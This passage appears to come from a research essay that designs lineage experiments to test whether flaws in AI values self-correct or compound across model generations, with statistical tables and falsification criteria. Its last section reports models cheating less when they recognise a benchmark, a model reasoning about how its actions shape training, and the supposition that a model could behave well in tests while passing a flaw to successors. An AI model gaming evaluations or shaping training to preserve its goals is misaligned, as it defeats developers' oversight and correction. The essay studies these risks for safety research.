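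Next, researchers would plant flaws of several sizes in copies of one model, and desirable traits of the same sizes in other copies. They could control the size with Kaplan's mixtures of correct and harmful advice. In half of the lineages, each model would only supply text for its successor. In the other half, each model would also learn what values the developers intend, and could inspect and change the training data. The difference between the halves would measure the models' own contribution to correcting errors, which is what Christiano's argument is about.

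To estimate *k*, researchers would compare pairs of lineages that get the same training but start with different errors, so that *b* cancels. After one generation, the results for *k* = 0.95 and *k* = 1.05 differ by only a tenth of the original error. After ten generations, the error is 60% of its original size if *k* = 0.95 and 163% if *k* = 1.05.

Random variation makes the difference hard to see. Suppose a pair starts 40 points apart, and that chance moves each lineage by a typical 3 points (one standard deviation) per generation. The last two columns of the table give the range that would contain the result 95% of the time:

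| k | Expected gap after 1 generation | Expected gap after 10 | Range for one pair | Range for the average of ten pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 38 | 24 | 3 to 45 | 17 to 31 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 14 to 66 | 32 to 48 |
| 1.05 | 42 | 65 | 32 to 99 | 55 to 76 |

A single pair that ended 40 points apart would be compatible with all three values. Ten pairs would usually be enough to distinguish them, but would take 200 training runs. That is feasible with small models, since Vo and colleagues ran their whole study on a single rented graphics processor. If the average gap fell to 24 points, the estimate of *k* would be 0.95, with an interval from roughly 0.92 to 0.975.

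Small errors are much harder to study. A 5-point gap would shrink to 3 or grow to 8, and a test that can detect only 8-point differences would miss either change. Detecting a 2-point difference would take 16 times as many questions, about 480 instead of 30. Researchers can't avoid the problem by studying only large errors, because the basin claim is that lineages starting close to good values behave differently from those starting far away.

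Researchers also need to disturb the lineages. For example, they could make two copies of a fifth-generation model, train a flaw into one and follow the descendants of both. The yeast experiment used a day of salt exposure for the same purpose. Researchers should try several kinds of flaw, including some that give the model a reason to resist correction.

Finally, they would repeat everything with more capable models, because results from the smallest models may not hold for larger ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that self-distillation made the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 slightly more likely to refuse unsafe requests, but raised the 32-billion-parameter version's compliance with them by 64 percentage points. The test should therefore include lineages in which each model is larger than its predecessor, as it usually is in practice.

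Real models also learn from several earlier ones, which may be learning from each other. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, calculate the factor by which each model amplifies or reduces a disturbance that reaches it through training data from others. If two models train only on each other's output and real data, the system returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance whenever the product of their factors is less than 1. One model could have a factor of 1.2 as long as the other had a factor of 0.7, since 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Wei and colleagues assume that a fixed point exists, and their experiments with artificial data and small images agree with the analysis. However, their factors describe disturbances to models' parameters, and nobody has calculated such factors for models' values.

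An estimate of *k* does not explain why *k* has that value. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a framework in December, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, that could help. It measures which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Researchers could use it to find out whether a flaw grew because graders rewarded it or because it accompanied another rewarded habit.

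### Results that would count against each claim

| Claim | Results that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Good values have a basin of attraction | Lineages that start inside the stated edge don't return after a disturbance, or planted good traits fade as fast as flaws |
| Passing on values is a contraction | Some pairs stay the same distance apart or move further apart, or lineages settle at different levels |
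| Errors compound | Gaps between lineages stay constant or shrink, even if the errors themselves rise |

For the first row, defenders could predict, for example, that any lineage with fewer than 20% unacceptable answers will be below 5% within eight generations. If lineages that start at 15% are still there after eight generations, the prediction is wrong. Defenders could then propose a narrower basin, but they would have to test it on new lineages.

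Contraction is the easiest of the three claims to refute because it covers every pair of states, so a single pair that reliably moves apart disproves it. Even a hundred pairs that move closer together support the claim only for the range of flaws and models tested. For all three claims, researchers have to report the errors themselves as well as the gaps between states.

### Models that recognise tests and think about training

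These measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The blogger spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, but the trend isn't confined to one company. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost never recognising evaluations to nearly matching American ones within months.

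Measured errors could shrink only because models get better at recognising tests. Suppose every model in a lineage cheats 34% of the time, except when it recognises a test, when it cheats 7% of the time. If the first model recognises no tests, and the share recognised rises by ten percentage points per generation, measured cheating falls from 34% to 7% in ten generations. That gives an average *k* of 0.85, although the models still cheat 34% of the time when they don't recognise a test. Comparing pairs of lineages doesn't help, because the gap between two lineages also shrinks as both learn to recognise tests.

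Kaplan looked for this problem by having two AI models rate how much each question resembled a test. The most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, though he couldn't rule out an effect. Researchers running lineages could also tell randomly chosen models that they are being tested, as peralice did, and measure the difference this makes in each generation. If the difference grows over generations, falling error scores are suspect.

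A model might also change its behaviour because it expects that behaviour to shape later models. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research describe noticing this reasoning while reviewing ordinary tests of the language model GLM-5.3. Although nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. In their examples, it seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

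A model's reasoning about training could make errors shrink or persist. Christiano's argument depends on something like this reasoning, because a model trying to improve its successor has to consider how its actions will affect that successor. But a model trying to preserve a flaw could behave well in tests and still write training data that passes the flaw on. The measured error would fall while the inherited error stayed the same. Small models may not reason about training, so the lineages researchers can afford to train might provide little evidence about the ones that matter most.

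Højmark and Newman think this reasoning probably grew out of reinforcement learning, in models that had learned to work out what would earn a reward. They recommend looking for it throughout training, not only in the finished model. A lineage experiment could also tell some models that their outputs will train a successor and others that their outputs will be deleted, then train successors on the outputs of both groups. If *k* differs between the groups, it depends partly on what the models believe about their training, and an estimate from one group may not hold for the other.
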